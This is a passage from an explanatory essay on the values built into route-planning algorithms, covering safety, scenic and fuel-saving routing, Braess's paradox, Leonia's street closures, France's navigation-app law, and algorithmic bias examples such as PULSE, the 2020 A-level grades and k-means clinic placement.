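The case for such settings is that a wrong turn can be dangerous, especially for visitors who lack local knowledge. Solé, Sammarco and colleagues (2022) map crime rates and accidents in London and argue that choosing other routes can greatly improve drivers' safety. Carmody and Sowers (2019) define the best route as one that combines a short trip with a safe one. *FARSA* (2019) scores the safety of the roads themselves and uses the scores to adjust edge weights. In a demonstration in a large US city, the adjusted weights produced a longer route that avoided a low-scoring road. *FARSA* suggests that such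 rerouting could prevent many injuries and deaths, though one example isn't enough to estimate how many.

The objections about stereotypes are much weaker against *FARSA*'s approach, because a low score describes a road, not the people who live near it. Johnson and colleagues similarly suggest that safety routing could aim to prevent collisions instead of avoiding crime. They also suggest avoiding high-crime areas only when traffic is light, and favouring them at busy times to make up for the lost visitors.

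Johnson and colleagues tested what a setting like Waze's would do in San Francisco and New York by using a version of Dijkstra's algorithm to compute routes for about 5,000 random trips in each city. They ranked census tracts by crimes per unit of area and blocked the roads in the worst 10%, except those with speed limits above 70 km/h. Blocking every tract with above-average crime would have closed about a third of the tracts in each city. Dividing by area also makes a crowded district look worse than a quiet one, even when each visitor runs the same risk in both.

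In San Francisco, the areas that lost traffic had an average median household income of $72,566, compared with $87,352 in the areas that gained it. In New York, richer areas tended to lose traffic, though the income gap was smaller. The same rule can therefore affect rich and poor areas differently in different cities. Losing traffic may also help some people in an area and hurt others, since a shopkeeper may lose customers while the people upstairs get a quieter street.

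### Forty households on one road

Blocking a road is the crudest way to discourage its use, and a higher weight is a gentler one. Suppose that the numbers in the running example are driving times again, that 40 households line the road from B to T, and that somebody decides each household should add k minutes to its weight. The edge B-T then weighs 6 + 40k, and the route through B weighs 11 + 40k in total. The route through A still weighs 12. The best route therefore moves from B to A when

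11 + 40k > 12, which means k > 0.025.

Nobody has changed the algorithm, and driving through B still takes 11 minutes. The number k is an exchange rate between the driver's time and the residents' peace. Somebody who sets it at 0.025 minutes per household thinks a driver should accept arriving 1.5 seconds later to spare one household one passing car.

It also matters where else people live. If there are ten households on the road from A to T and none on the other roads, a large enough k makes C the best route:

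| k | Through A (12 + 10k) | Through B (11 + 40k) | Through C (14) | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 11 | 14 | B |
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 13 | 14 | A |
| 0.25 | 14.5 | 21 | 14 | C |

The best route changes from B to A at two seconds per household and from A to C at twelve seconds.

The usual argument for a positive k is that traffic past people's homes is an externality, which *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* defines as a cost or benefit of one person's decision that falls on someone who had no say in it. *Routes of Health*, a report on navigation apps, criticizes them for sending hurried drivers along streets near schools and parks, which planners had deliberately placed away from main roads. This is a reason to add weight to such streets, but not necessarily to base that weight on the number of households. A school has no households, so the formula above would ignore its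 pupils.

There are also arguments for leaving k at zero. The road from B to T is public, and the people who live on it presumably drive past other people's homes too. If the local authority wants fewer cars there, it can lower the speed limit. The road takes 6 minutes at 50 km/h and 7.5 minutes at 40 km/h, so the lower limit would make the route through A faster even with k at zero. A defender of zero can say that such decisions belong to elected authorities, not an app company. However, this only works if the authorities know about the problem and act on it, and a lower speed limit also slows down the residents.

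In practice, the company that runs the app chooses k. Safe Routes Partnership, an American organisation that promotes walking and cycling, points out that private companies own the main navigation apps and choose routes with proprietary algorithms. A company that has never thought about households has in effect set k to zero. It could instead let drivers choose k, or let cities set it for their own streets. In a fact sheet for policymakers, Safe Routes Partnership suggests that the US Department of Transportation could regulate how autonomous vehicles choose their routes.

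### Beautiful, quiet and happy routes

Researchers have tried several alternatives to the fastest route. *The Shortest Path to Happiness* (Quercia, Schifanella and Aiello, 2014) used votes from a website that showed two London street scenes and asked which was more beautiful, was quieter or made people happier. Over four months, 3,301 people took part. The researchers divided central London into 532 squares, each 200 metres across, and scored them for each quality. For each trip, they generated many short paths and picked the one with the best average score. A shortest-path algorithm could not have made this choice from edge weights alone, because it minimises the sum of the weights along a path, not their average.

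They tested the method on 190 pairs of landmarks. Compared with the shortest routes, the beautiful routes scored 30% higher for beauty, the quiet ones 26% higher for quiet and the happy ones 30% higher for happiness. These routes were 12% longer on average, which added about seven and a half minutes of walking. Detours were proportionally larger for short trips, at about 40% for destinations a kilometre away.

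The scores reflect the tastes of the people who voted. About 29% of the participants connected from outside the UK, and of the 515 who gave personal details, 66% were men. Tastes also differed among the 30 people in a follow-up. Several liked the cafés and shops of Charlotte Street, while one thought that a busy Charlotte Street would not cheer up a friend. Quercia and colleagues suggest personalised routes as a partial remedy.

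Personalisation would not help the places that the routes leave out. Brasuell (2014), in *What's Missed When Taking the Scenic Route?*, reports Rachel Jaffe's worry that the method would hide the less attractive parts of a city. If people rarely see these districts, it may be harder to win support for improving them.

Johnson and colleagues adapted the method to driving and examined its side effects in San Francisco, New York, London and Manila. For trips of 10 to 11 kilometres, scenic routes had four or five more turns than the fastest ones, which makes driving harder and possibly more dangerous. The share of time spent on slow local roads was typically 25–50% higher. In San Francisco, scenic routes cut the time on highways by about 70%, and traffic increased around Golden Gate Park and the waterfront.

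Scenic routing moved traffic towards richer areas with real taxi trips in San Francisco, but towards poorer areas with random trips. With the taxi trips, average median household income was $97,639 in the areas that gained traffic and $92,135 in those that lost it. The travel times came from speed limits, not live traffic, and the study did not model how drivers would respond to each other. Even so, it shows that a route can add little to its driver's travel time and still have sizeable effects on other people, which comparing travel times alone would not reveal.

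*HappyRouting*, a more recent example, adds a penalty to travel time where it predicts that the driver will feel negative or neutral emotions. The paper acknowledges that scenic routing may bring more traffic to quiet residential areas, but the system predicts only the driver's emotions.

### Fuel-saving routes in Google Maps

In September 2025, 45 million people in Brazil took a fuel-saving route, according to Google, which estimates that they saved 2.1 million litres of fuel, or less than a twentieth of a litre each. Google's *AI for sustainability* puts the worldwide saving for 2025 at more than 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The company calculates the saving by comparing the fuel used on the chosen routes with the fuel that the fastest routes would probably have used.

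Google Maps predicts how much fuel or energy each route would use. If the most efficient route isn't the fastest, the app recommends it only if the savings are "meaningful" and the increase in driving time is small. Somebody at Google had to decide what counts as meaningful and small. A company that cared more about emissions could use the same map and fuel predictions but accept longer delays.

The result also depends on the car. According to Google's help page, diesel cars have their greatest advantage on highways, while hybrid and electric cars do better in stop-and-go traffic and on hills. If drivers don't enter an engine type, the app defaults to petrol, the most common type in most countries, so electric car drivers who never open the settings may get a route suited to a petrol car. Drivers can also turn off the preference for fuel-efficient routes. Google Maps Platform, which companies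 use to build routing into their own apps, leaves fuel use out of the default route and offers a fuel-efficient route as an additional option.

Weighting edges by fuel use can conflict with protecting residents. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) simulated traffic in San Jose, California, and found that fuel-saving routes moved cars from highways to residential streets. These routes also significantly raised the share of schools exposed to medium or high traffic, which was 9% in the baseline. The simulation optimised fuel use for the city as a whole, so it doesn't show that Google's feature has this effect.

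### Weights learned from drivers

A company can also infer the weights from the routes that people actually take. Barnes and colleagues, who work at Google, did this with inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the highest reward. The inverse method starts with people's actions and infers the rewards that would explain them. In route planning, a reward is a negative cost, so the method infers edge weights. In outline it works like this:

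1. Start with weights based on predicted travel times and some hand-tuned penalties, for example for U-turns and unpaved roads.
2. Take a recorded trip and compute which routes the current weights favour between the same two places.
3. Adjust the model so that roads the driver used more than predicted become cheaper, and roads the driver used less than predicted become more expensive.
4. Repeat this with many other trips.

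The training data were 110 million trips from a two-week period. The largest model had 360 million parameters, including a separate adjustment for every edge. After training, Google can store the edge weights and run an ordinary graph search on them. The researchers kept every edge weight non-negative, as Dijkstra's algorithm requires. Training also uses Dijkstra's algorithm, to find the best routes under the current weights.

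For car trips worldwide, the fastest route was identical to the driver's route 38.9% of the time. The hand-tuned penalties raised this to 42.8%, and the learned weights to 49.6%. Barnes and colleagues report the gain from the learned weights as a 15.9% improvement relative to the hand-tuned version. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they tested in nine metropolitan areas, the improvement was 24.1%.

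Learning from drivers' behaviour makes use of things they know that are missing from the map. The model corrected the mistake about the gate in Nottingham because so many people drove through it. Learning from behaviour also spares engineers from guessing how much drivers dislike U-turns. Separate models trained for different regions did worse outside their own region, which suggests that local habits matter.

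However, a choice of route doesn't reveal the reason for it. Suppose most drivers in the running example go through A although B is a minute faster. The method can fit this choice by adding more than a minute to the weight of B-T. The road may have speed bumps, or the drivers may want to spare the 40 households. The weight would be the same as if someone had set k above 0.025, but nobody would have decided that residents should count. If drivers avoided B-T out of prejudice against the people who live there, the weight could rise in the same way. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the model will learn some weights that do not reflect users' real preferences.

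The standard comes from the habits of people who drive with Google's navigation switched on. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, and experts in routing data helped clean the rest. Residents of B-T count only when they drive, so their wish for a quiet street has no direct influence. The study also left out walking and cycling because of engineering constraints. Since the drivers were using navigation, many were probably following its directions, in which case the new weights partly copy the old ones.

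Learned weights still depend on value judgements, but different ones from those behind a hand-set penalty. Somebody decides whose trips to use and which to discard, and sets the goal of matching drivers' choices. A city that wanted to change how people drive would have little reason to adopt that goal.

### Commercial influence

Companies influence routes by choosing what to optimise, which defaults to set and which kinds of travel to support. Google's help page lists some of the factors it uses, such as live traffic and the simplicity of the route, but these are only examples, and outsiders can't check the full formula.

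Researchers can compare a navigation service's routes with other possible routes. Johnson and colleagues found in 2017 that routes from Google and MapQuest resembled the simplest routes more than the fastest ones, so both companies were probably taking simplicity into account. In San Francisco and New York, they found no sign that either service was avoiding whole neighbourhoods. They couldn't include Waze because it offered no public access to its routes.

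Patents are weaker evidence, because they show that a company considered an idea but not that it used it. In a patent application for Uber, Chokshi, Alon and Jeon (2020) describe how a program could choose routes using safety data for each road segment. Microsoft holds a patent on steering pedestrians away from unsafe areas.

The idea that businesses pay navigation companies to send drivers past their doors is conjecture, though a company could easily do this by lowering some edge weights. In the running example, if a shop were on the road between C and T, the company would have to lower that road's weight by more than 3 minutes before the algorithm chose the route through C. The 2017 comparison doesn't rule out such payments, because it tested for changes across whole areas and could have missed a few favoured streets.

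## What changes when many people follow the computed routes?

Dijkstra's algorithm treats every edge weight as fixed while it runs. This is harmless for one car, which barely affects traffic. But when a navigation service routes thousands of drivers, the roads they take get slower. Each driver can then be on the route that is best for them, even though all of them would be better off if they had spread out differently.

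### A new road that slows everyone down

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the best-known case of this in 1968. In a common classroom version, 4,000 drivers go from S to T every morning, through either P or Q. Each narrow road (S-P and Q-T) takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it, and each wide road (P-T and S-Q) always takes 45 minutes.

If 2,000 drivers take each route, each narrow road takes 20 minutes and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Nobody gains by switching, because one more car would make the other route slightly slower.

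Now the city opens a link from P to Q that takes no time to cross. On the first morning, traffic is still evenly split, so the path S-P-Q-T takes 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes, and Dijkstra's algorithm returns it to every driver who requests a route. Drivers switch to this path, and once all 4,000 use both narrow roads, the trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes.

Everyone now loses 15 minutes a day, and no driver can avoid the loss by changing routes alone. Someone who returns to the old route through P spends 40 minutes on the narrow road and 45 on the wide one, for a total of 85, and the old route through Q takes just as long. Even a full narrow road is quicker than a wide one, so the link is the better choice whatever the other drivers do. If someone runs Dijkstra's algorithm again on the new travel times, it correctly returns S-P-Q-T as the shortest route.

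### Equilibrium and optimum

Traffic engineers call this outcome a user equilibrium because no driver can shorten their trip by changing route while the others keep theirs. A system optimum is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time for all drivers. Before the link opened, the even split was both a user equilibrium and a system optimum.

With the link open, the average trip is shortest when 500 drivers use the link and 1,750 stay on each old route. Each narrow road then carries 2,250 cars and takes 22.5 minutes. The average trip takes about 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the link existed. But the 500 arrive after 45 minutes and the other 3,500 after 67.5, so somebody would have to decide who gets to use the link.

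Drivers who share their positions through a navigation app help each other avoid jams, but the app can still give each of them the route that suits that driver alone. In *Les applications GPS, plus libérales que sociales*, the mathematician Étienne Ghys (2023) contrasts "selfish" choices of route with social ones and questions the view, held by many drivers, that these apps are cooperative.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that on any network of roads with linear delays, the total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum. A road has linear delays if its travel time is a fixed part plus a part proportional to the number of cars. In the example, the ratio is 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

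A later proof takes only a few lines. For each road, let x be the number of cars at equilibrium, y the number at the optimum, and ax + b the travel time with x cars. The sums run over all roads.

1. At equilibrium, every driver is on a fastest route. If travel times stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, moving drivers to the optimal pattern would save nothing, so Σ x(ax + b) ≤ Σ y(ax + b).
2. For each road, y(ax + b) = y(ay + b) + a·y(x − y). The terms y(ay + b) add up to the total time at the optimum.
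3. Since y and x − y add up to x, their product is at most x²/4. So a·y(x − y) ≤ ax²/4 ≤ x(ax + b)/4.
4. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimal total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. Rearranging gives the factor of 4/3.

A shortest-path algorithm compares routes as in step 1, treating travel times as fixed. The proof shows how much worse the result can be when those times change.

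A network of just two roads can reach the bound. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes, while the other takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and proportionally less otherwise. At equilibrium everyone takes the second road, and the trip takes 60 minutes. If half took the first road instead, the average would be 45 minutes. Real roads slow down more sharply as they fill, and for the fourth-power formula that traffic engineers often use, the bound rises to about 2.15. These are worst cases, and a typical city may be much closer to its optimum.

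### When more drivers have the app

Commuters can reach an equilibrium by trial and error, without a computer. An app speeds this up by telling them about roads they would not have found. Suppose only app users know about the link from P to Q, and the other drivers keep splitting evenly between the old routes.

| Drivers with the app | Their trip (minutes) | Other drivers' trip (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
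|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

Traffic happens to reach the system optimum when 500 drivers use the app. Beyond 1,000 users, the app makes the average trip take longer than it did without the link. Yet at every stage, users arrive sooner than other drivers, so each remaining driver has a reason to install it.

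Simulations give similar results, at least for small networks. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* reviews earlier studies, most of them of a single corridor or a small network, in which congestion rose with the share of app users. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) also models how traffic changes over time. App users follow live recommendations, and the share of traffic on each route shifts as the roads fill. Part of the traffic can get stuck at the origin, with congestion building up at the entrance to the network.

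*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) combines GPS data on trips in Florence, Milan and Rome with route recommendations from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. It simulates traffic at different levels of adoption, with randomly chosen vehicles following the recommendations, and compares the results. The recommendations substantially changed which roads the vehicles used and how much carbon dioxide they emitted.

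Fuel-saving routes raise the same problem as fast ones. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) points out that one driver's saving is negligible for a city, but mass adoption changes congestion, which affects every driver's fuel use. It therefore uses traffic forecasts for six US cities to compare the equilibrium when drivers consider only time with the equilibrium when they also consider carbon. Adding up individual drivers' savings as if other traffic stayed the same could give a very different figure.

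There is also evidence that computed routes can relieve congestion when they are coordinated. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) presents CityNav, a system that uses language models to coordinate the routes of many vehicles. In a simulation of New York City, cars that followed Dijkstra's algorithm congested central areas. CityNav markedly reduced this congestion and spread traffic more evenly over the other roads. This supports coordinated routing more than current navigation apps, since the congestion occurred when each car's route was computed individually.

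Bellenguez and colleagues consider the more favourable view that today's apps annoy a few residents but distribute traffic better overall. They add that such gains may not last, because people who worry less about jams make trips they would otherwise have avoided. Nobody can observe how the same people would have driven that day without the apps, so the effect on total congestion in a real city is hard to measure.

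### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia is a small town in New Jersey, about a mile west of the George Washington Bridge to New York. Drivers had used it as a shortcut for decades. According to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), the police chief, Tom Rowe, said that apps such as Waze had begun sending thousands of cars a day through the town, which had 18 police officers. The mayor, Judah Zeigler, told CBS News that the apps were directing 8,000 additional vehicles onto side streets. Both figures come from officials defending the town's response, and a count of cars alone can't distinguish drivers who followed an app from those who already knew the way.

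In January 2018 the town closed about 60 side streets to through traffic at rush hour. BTPM (2018), a public broadcaster in New York State, reported that residents and anyone with a destination in Leonia could still use them, and that three main roads stayed open to all. The penalty was $200 or up to 15 days in jail. Rowe also persuaded navigation companies to mark the streets as "Do Not Enter" in their apps, and the local news site Daily Voice reported that this worked. In graph terms, the companies deleted some edges for through traffic.

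Within a month of the closures, businesses in Leonia itself complained that they were losing customers, and the town designed clearer signs, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018).

That August, a court voided all three ordinances in a lawsuit brought by the lawyer Jacqueline Rosa and joined by the state's transport department. Judge Bariso (2018) recounts in a later opinion, *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, that the closures affected Grand Avenue, a state road, so the town had needed the department's approval but never asked for it. The court rejected the town's argument that only the streets next to Grand Avenue should reopen. In September the council passed two new ordinances. It put the streets that meet Grand Avenue and another main road in a separate ordinance, which it planned to submit for approval.

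### Drivers, residents, operators and authorities

Leonia's dispute involved several groups with opposing interests. Bellenguez and colleagues have their students list such groups before designing an app, and observe that students often think only of its direct users. Their own list also includes the operator, which needs the app to be profitable; the technical team; advertisers; public authorities, which want routes to fit their transport policies; residents, who want quiet and safe streets; and the Earth, because of its environmental limits.

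The driver's conflict with residents arises partly from how the service gets its data. Live travel times come from users' phones, so the service needs a great many users to work well. When that many people follow its routes, they fill side streets that planners never meant for through traffic. Residents then get noise, pollution and a share of the bill for road repairs, and jams may delay access to a hospital, sometimes when each driver saves very little time. The driver may also live on such a street elsewhere, and suffer in the evening from the kind of route that was convenient in the morning.

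The operator and elected authorities are in conflict over who decides what a street is for. Drawing on Dominique Cardon and Maxime Crépel, Bellenguez and colleagues argue that operators base their legitimacy on efficiency and local authorities on elections. A council can weigh a school's needs against a commuter's and hear objections from both. When an app sends traffic past the school, the same decision is made through a technical choice that nobody has debated, and no single driver is responsible for the result.

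This argument is persuasive about residents, who can vote the council out, but less so about everyone else. Commuters to New York couldn't vote in Leonia, and the council had good reason to favour the people who could. An operator at least has customers on both sides of a town boundary. New Jersey law addresses this problem by requiring the state to approve local rules that affect state roads, based on safety and traffic flow.

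### Countermeasures and their limits

A town can discourage through traffic by changing its streets. Closures and one-way streets remove edges from the graph, while speed bumps, traffic lights and 30 km/h zones raise edge weights. These changes also affect drivers who don't use an app. Some authorities change a road's official category to give the algorithm misleading data. Bellenguez and colleagues warn that residents pay for these measures, that their own trips become slower, and that the traffic may move to the next neighbourhood.

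Closing a road can speed up traffic elsewhere. In Braess's network, closing the link cuts every trip from 80 minutes to 65. But a town would need a model of its traffic to know whether it has such a link. Leonia, for its part, closed its streets to protect residents, not to speed up the commute.

Cities can also work through the apps. Lyon has its own app, but people passing through have little reason to install it. Waze exchanges data with public authorities through its Connected Citizens Program. Bellenguez and colleagues object that such partnerships only reach large cities, and that they make an elected authority depend on a private company that may change its terms. They also suggest that the software could direct drivers to major waypoints and use live traffic data only for the last few kilometres. Long-distance drivers would then presumably stay on main roads and sit in some jams they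 could have avoided.

### The French rules

France has tried to regulate the routes themselves. Zulesi (2021), in *Amendement n° 6015*, an amendment to a climate bill, argued that some route planners were sending drivers around jams on roads too small for mass traffic, with nuisances for quiet residential areas and schools. Parliament adopted a version of the proposal in August 2021 as Article L. 1115-8-1 of the Transport Code. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, lists what navigation services have to do under the article:

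- show the traffic restrictions in low-emission zones, which keep out the most polluting vehicles;
- not exclusively favour private vehicles, or the mass use of secondary roads not intended for heavy through traffic;
- rank the suggested routes by environmental impact, especially greenhouse gas emissions;
- tell users about restrictions on heavy lorries.

A decree of 3 August 2022 specifies that services must automatically show the greenhouse gas emissions of each route alongside basic information such as travel time. Figures for nitrogen oxides and fine particles may be behind a link. Services must also display messages such as a suggestion to walk or cycle on short trips. According to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Decree No 2022-1119 relating to digital travel assistance services* (2022), services that cover several means of transport must highlight the routes with the lowest emissions.

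The rule on secondary roads is weaker than the rules on display, because the decree only has services "strive" ("s'efforcent") to offer a route that avoids the mass use of such roads. A road's traffic authority can classify it as secondary, and the national mapping institute is to record this in a database that services have to take into account. Services may ignore the classification when an accident, roadworks, a closure, bad weather or temporary traffic management disrupts the main network.

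Bellenguez and colleagues also mention a 10% threshold, which apparently means that a route on secondary roads has to shorten the trip by at least that much. In the earlier example, the route through A takes 12 minutes and the route through B takes 11, so going through B saves about 8%. If B-T were a secondary road, a driver would therefore have to go through A. The article of the law does not list this threshold among its duties.

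Enforcement was slow to follow, and apps can't apply a road classification that nobody has entered. In May 2023 the deputy Dominique Potier complained in a written question to the government, *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation*, that apps still sent heavy traffic along secondary roads and past schools. The government replied in October that it was still developing the online service for reporting lorry restrictions, and that the mapping institute was planning a portal where local authorities could edit the road database.

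The 2021 law also gave local transport authorities a right to data from navigation services, so that they could see how people travel. In early 2023 this right had not yet taken effect. Privacy law seemed to require each user's consent, and the data would be less representative if many users refused. A 2024 draft from the Ministère du partenariat avec les territoires et de la décentralisation, *Décret relatif aux conditions d'application de l'article L.1214-8-3 du code des transports*, would have services provide anonymised data on positions, times and speeds, and let them claim compensation for anonymising it.

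Article L. 1115-8-1 was nearly repealed because of its link with low-emission zones. In 2025 the lower house voted to abolish both the zones and the article. AF3V's *Suppression des ZFE* (2025), a joint statement by cycling, walking and environmental groups, protested that the rule on secondary roads had little or nothing to do with the zones and that deputies had not debated its loss. Parliament gave the bill final approval in April 2026. On 21 May the Constitutional Council struck out the abolition because it was too remote from the bill's subject, according to The Connexion's *Constitutional Council blocks removal of low-emission zones for drivers in France*. The article therefore remained in force. On 23 June, Meurin, Allegret-Pilot and colleagues tabled a new bill, *Proposition de loi visant à abroger les zones à faibles émissions-mobilités* (2026), that would repeal the zones and the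 article.

### Is this only a fact about use?

Someone who considers Dijkstra's algorithm neutral can accept all of this and reply that it concerns how people use the algorithm. This reply has considerable merit. Braess's paradox arises with any exact algorithm, and even when drivers use no algorithm. Drivers used Leonia as a shortcut long before Waze. The algorithm would also guide drivers to the system optimum if each weight included the delay that one more car causes to the others. In Braess's network, a narrow road would then have a weight of 2n/100 minutes instead of n/100. With 2,250 cars on each narrow road, all three routes would have a weight of 90, and no driver would have a reason to switch.

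The reply is less convincing if it suggests that the drivers are at fault. In Braess's network, everyone uses the service as the operator intended, and the harm arises because so many people do so. Only the operator can see all 4,000 requests. One could call the result emergent bias if it falls unfairly on one group, such as the residents of side streets, but after cases like Leonia an operator can hardly call it unexpected.

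Determinism, an advantage of the algorithm in the argument from repetition, can also do harm at this scale. Suppose the link is closed, the routes through P and Q have equal weights, and all 4,000 drivers ask for directions before any of them sets off. A fixed rule for ties gives them all the same route, which takes 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, while the other route stays empty. If the service uses those travel times for the next morning's directions, it sends everyone the other way, and the trip takes 85 minutes again.

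The service could avoid this by choosing each driver's route with a fair coin flip. It could also keep the same deterministic algorithm but add each car to the weights before computing the next driver's route. The drivers would then divide evenly between P and Q, and each trip would take 65 minutes.

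## Does the argument extend to systems that learn from data?

A route planner based on Dijkstra's algorithm follows rules that people wrote down in full. For many of the systems that critics call biased, such as those that recognise faces or estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, engineers instead run a learning algorithm on past examples. The algorithm sets the numbers in a model, which then makes predictions about new cases. Janowicz considers the best-known kind of model, the neural network.

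### Neutral parts

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a satellite image, into an output, such as "building" or "no building". It does this mostly by multiplying and adding numbers, layer after layer. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, which are its parameters. (Engineers also call them weights, but they have nothing to do with edge weights.) Another common component is softmax, which turns scores x₁, …, xₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that they can serve as probabilities:

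softmax(xᵢ) = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

Scores of 2 for "building" and 1 for "no building" become about 0.73 and 0.27.

In *Philosophical Foundations of GeoAI*, Janowicz calls each of these steps neutral, partly because the same steps serve very different tasks. He admits that this is "not a watertight argument" for the neutrality of whole networks. Developers decide how to combine the parts, how many layers to use, which training data to include and how to measure success. They also set the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not change. Any of these decisions can bias the finished system.

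A program that rejects every loan application from one part of town consists of simple comparisons, which are as neutral as multiplication. Every program is made of steps like these, so their neutrality can't distinguish a fair program from an unfair one. The case for the neutrality of Dijkstra's algorithm is stronger because it concerns the whole procedure, which provably returns a path with the smallest total weight.

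Janowicz also gives an example of a system that isn't neutral about geography. He asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for a picture of a forest 20 times. None of the pictures showed snow, night or a rainforest, and most showed foggy autumn woods of pine-like trees. He cautions that this small test isn't representative, but thinks the pictures probably reflect which places the training images and their labels covered.

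### A blurry photograph of Barack Obama

If the training images explain the forests, perhaps data explain bias in general. Two well-known researchers argued about this in June 2020 because of PULSE, a Duke University program that turns a blurry photograph of a face into a sharp one. From a blurry picture of Barack Obama, it produced a sharp image of a white man. VentureBeat reported that it also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair.

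Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied to a tweet about the Obama picture that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He wrote that PULSE made everyone look white because its training pictures showed mainly white people, and that exactly the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered that she was "sick of this framing", according to Synced (2020). She held that bias in the dataset doesn't explain all the harms such systems cause.

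LeCun then clarified, in tweets that The Gradient reproduces, that he had not meant data are the only cause of bias. He listed five causes: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and deployment. Features are the properties of an input that a model uses, such as the distance between the eyes. Engineers used to choose them by hand, which introduced bias, but modern networks learn them from raw pixels, so LeCun concluded that data are now the primary source. He and Gebru agreed that bias has several causes but differed about how much the causes other than data matter.

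More varied data did not make PULSE equally reliable. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that PULSE's accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90% after its creators retrained it on a more diverse dataset.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher, pointed to the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. He imagined training a system on the whole American population. With squared errors, he wrote, almost everyone would look white, but with absolute errors more people might look Black. He was right that the choice matters, but the effect can go the other way. Suppose ten sharp faces fit a blurry picture, and a patch of skin has brightness 200 in seven of them and 100 in the other three. The mean, 170, minimizes the total squared error. The median, 200, minimizes the total absolute error, so the three darker faces don't affect the result.

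LeCun's own remedy was to show the system each category of face equally often during training. As another participant replied, that is also an algorithmic choice. If a change to either the data or the training procedure would have prevented the result, calling only one of them the cause is misleading.

A more basic difference from a shortest-path algorithm is that PULSE's input doesn't determine its output. In a graph, the edge weights completely determine the shortest distance. PULSE looks for a realistic face that shrinks to the blurry picture it received, but many sharp faces shrink to the same picture, just as 50 and 150 have the same average as 100 and 100. Which face it produces depends on what the face generator inside PULSE learned from its training pictures.

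### Bias that correct data would not remove

Stinson discusses this dispute and argues that algorithms themselves can be biased. Bias can enter when people choose a problem, collect data, design an algorithm, build a model or use it. Stinson places "algorithms themselves" in the design and model-building stages, using "algorithm" in the intermediate sense described earlier, to mean a set of rules together with a task.

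One of Stinson's examples is collaborative filtering, a method that recommends films or songs because similar users liked them. It tends to recommend popular items too often. Suppose two films each please 80% of their viewers, but 100 people have rated the first and only 10 have rated the second. The first has 80 likes and the second has 8, so a program that recommends the film with more likes sends the next 100 viewers to the first. That film then has 160 likes, while the second still has 8. A new film has no likes, so the program never recommends it.

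All the ratings in this example are honest. The second film has too few of them, which is partly a problem with the data, but the program's recommendations keep the number low. Both films have 80% likes, so a program that compared the share of likes could recommend either. So far this is only statistical bias. Stinson thinks it becomes morally significant when it hides works made by and for minorities, so that their creators earn less and struggle to fund their next work.

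Stinson's example from model building is the 2020 A-level results in England. The pandemic had forced the cancellation of A-levels, the exams that help decide university places. An algorithm adjusted teachers' grades to keep results in line with earlier years. According to Stinson, the model gave too much weight to each school's past results. If no pupil at a school had ever got an A*, the highest grade, nobody there could get one that year. If 10% of a school's pupils had usually failed, the lowest-ranked 10% failed, whatever their individual records. Some pupils dropped from an A* to a C and lost places at elite universities. Pupils at state schools in poor neighbourhoods tended to lose out, while those at private schools fared better. The grades were reversed after days of protest.

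Stinson argues that the fault was in forcing individual pupils to fit their school's record so closely. The training data weren't the problem, because they included every school's exam record, and it was reasonable to correct for schools whose teachers had been generous in the past. Stinson seems right, since a school's history can predict the results of a whole year group fairly well and still be a bad reason to deny one pupil a grade. But someone who uses "algorithm" in the narrow sense would say that officials had posed the wrong problem by asking for grades that matched past patterns, when pupils wanted grades that reflected their own work.

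### Two clinics on one road

The algorithm is easier to separate from the problem in a smaller example, the k-means method. It divides points into k groups, called clusters, and gives each cluster a centre. Its objective is to minimise the total squared distance from the points to their nearest centres. Stinson cites work by Ghadiri and colleagues showing that minimising this total can neglect a small group far from the rest, even in artificial data with no errors.

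Suppose a road has 50 households at kilometre 0, 50 at kilometre 10 and 5 at kilometre 20, and a health service uses k-means to place two clinics. The best places are kilometre 0 and the average position of the other 55 households:

(50 × 10 + 5 × 20) / 55 ≈ 10.9

The five remote households are then 9.1 kilometres from a clinic. Because there are only five, their long trips add relatively little to the total.

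Another objective is to minimise the average squared distance of whichever group is worse off, with the first 100 households as one group and the last five as the other. If the second clinic is at kilometre c, between 10 and 20, the averages are (c − 10)²/2 for the large group and (20 − c)² for the small one. The large group's average is divided by 2 because half its members live next to the first clinic. Moving the second clinic within this range helps one group and hurts the other, so the larger average is smallest where the two are equal, at c ≈ 15.9.

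| The program minimises | Clinics at km | Trip from km 0 | Trip from km 10 | Trip from km 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| total squared distance | 0 and 10.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| the worse group's average squared distance | 0 and 15.9 | 0 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| total distance, not squared | 0 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

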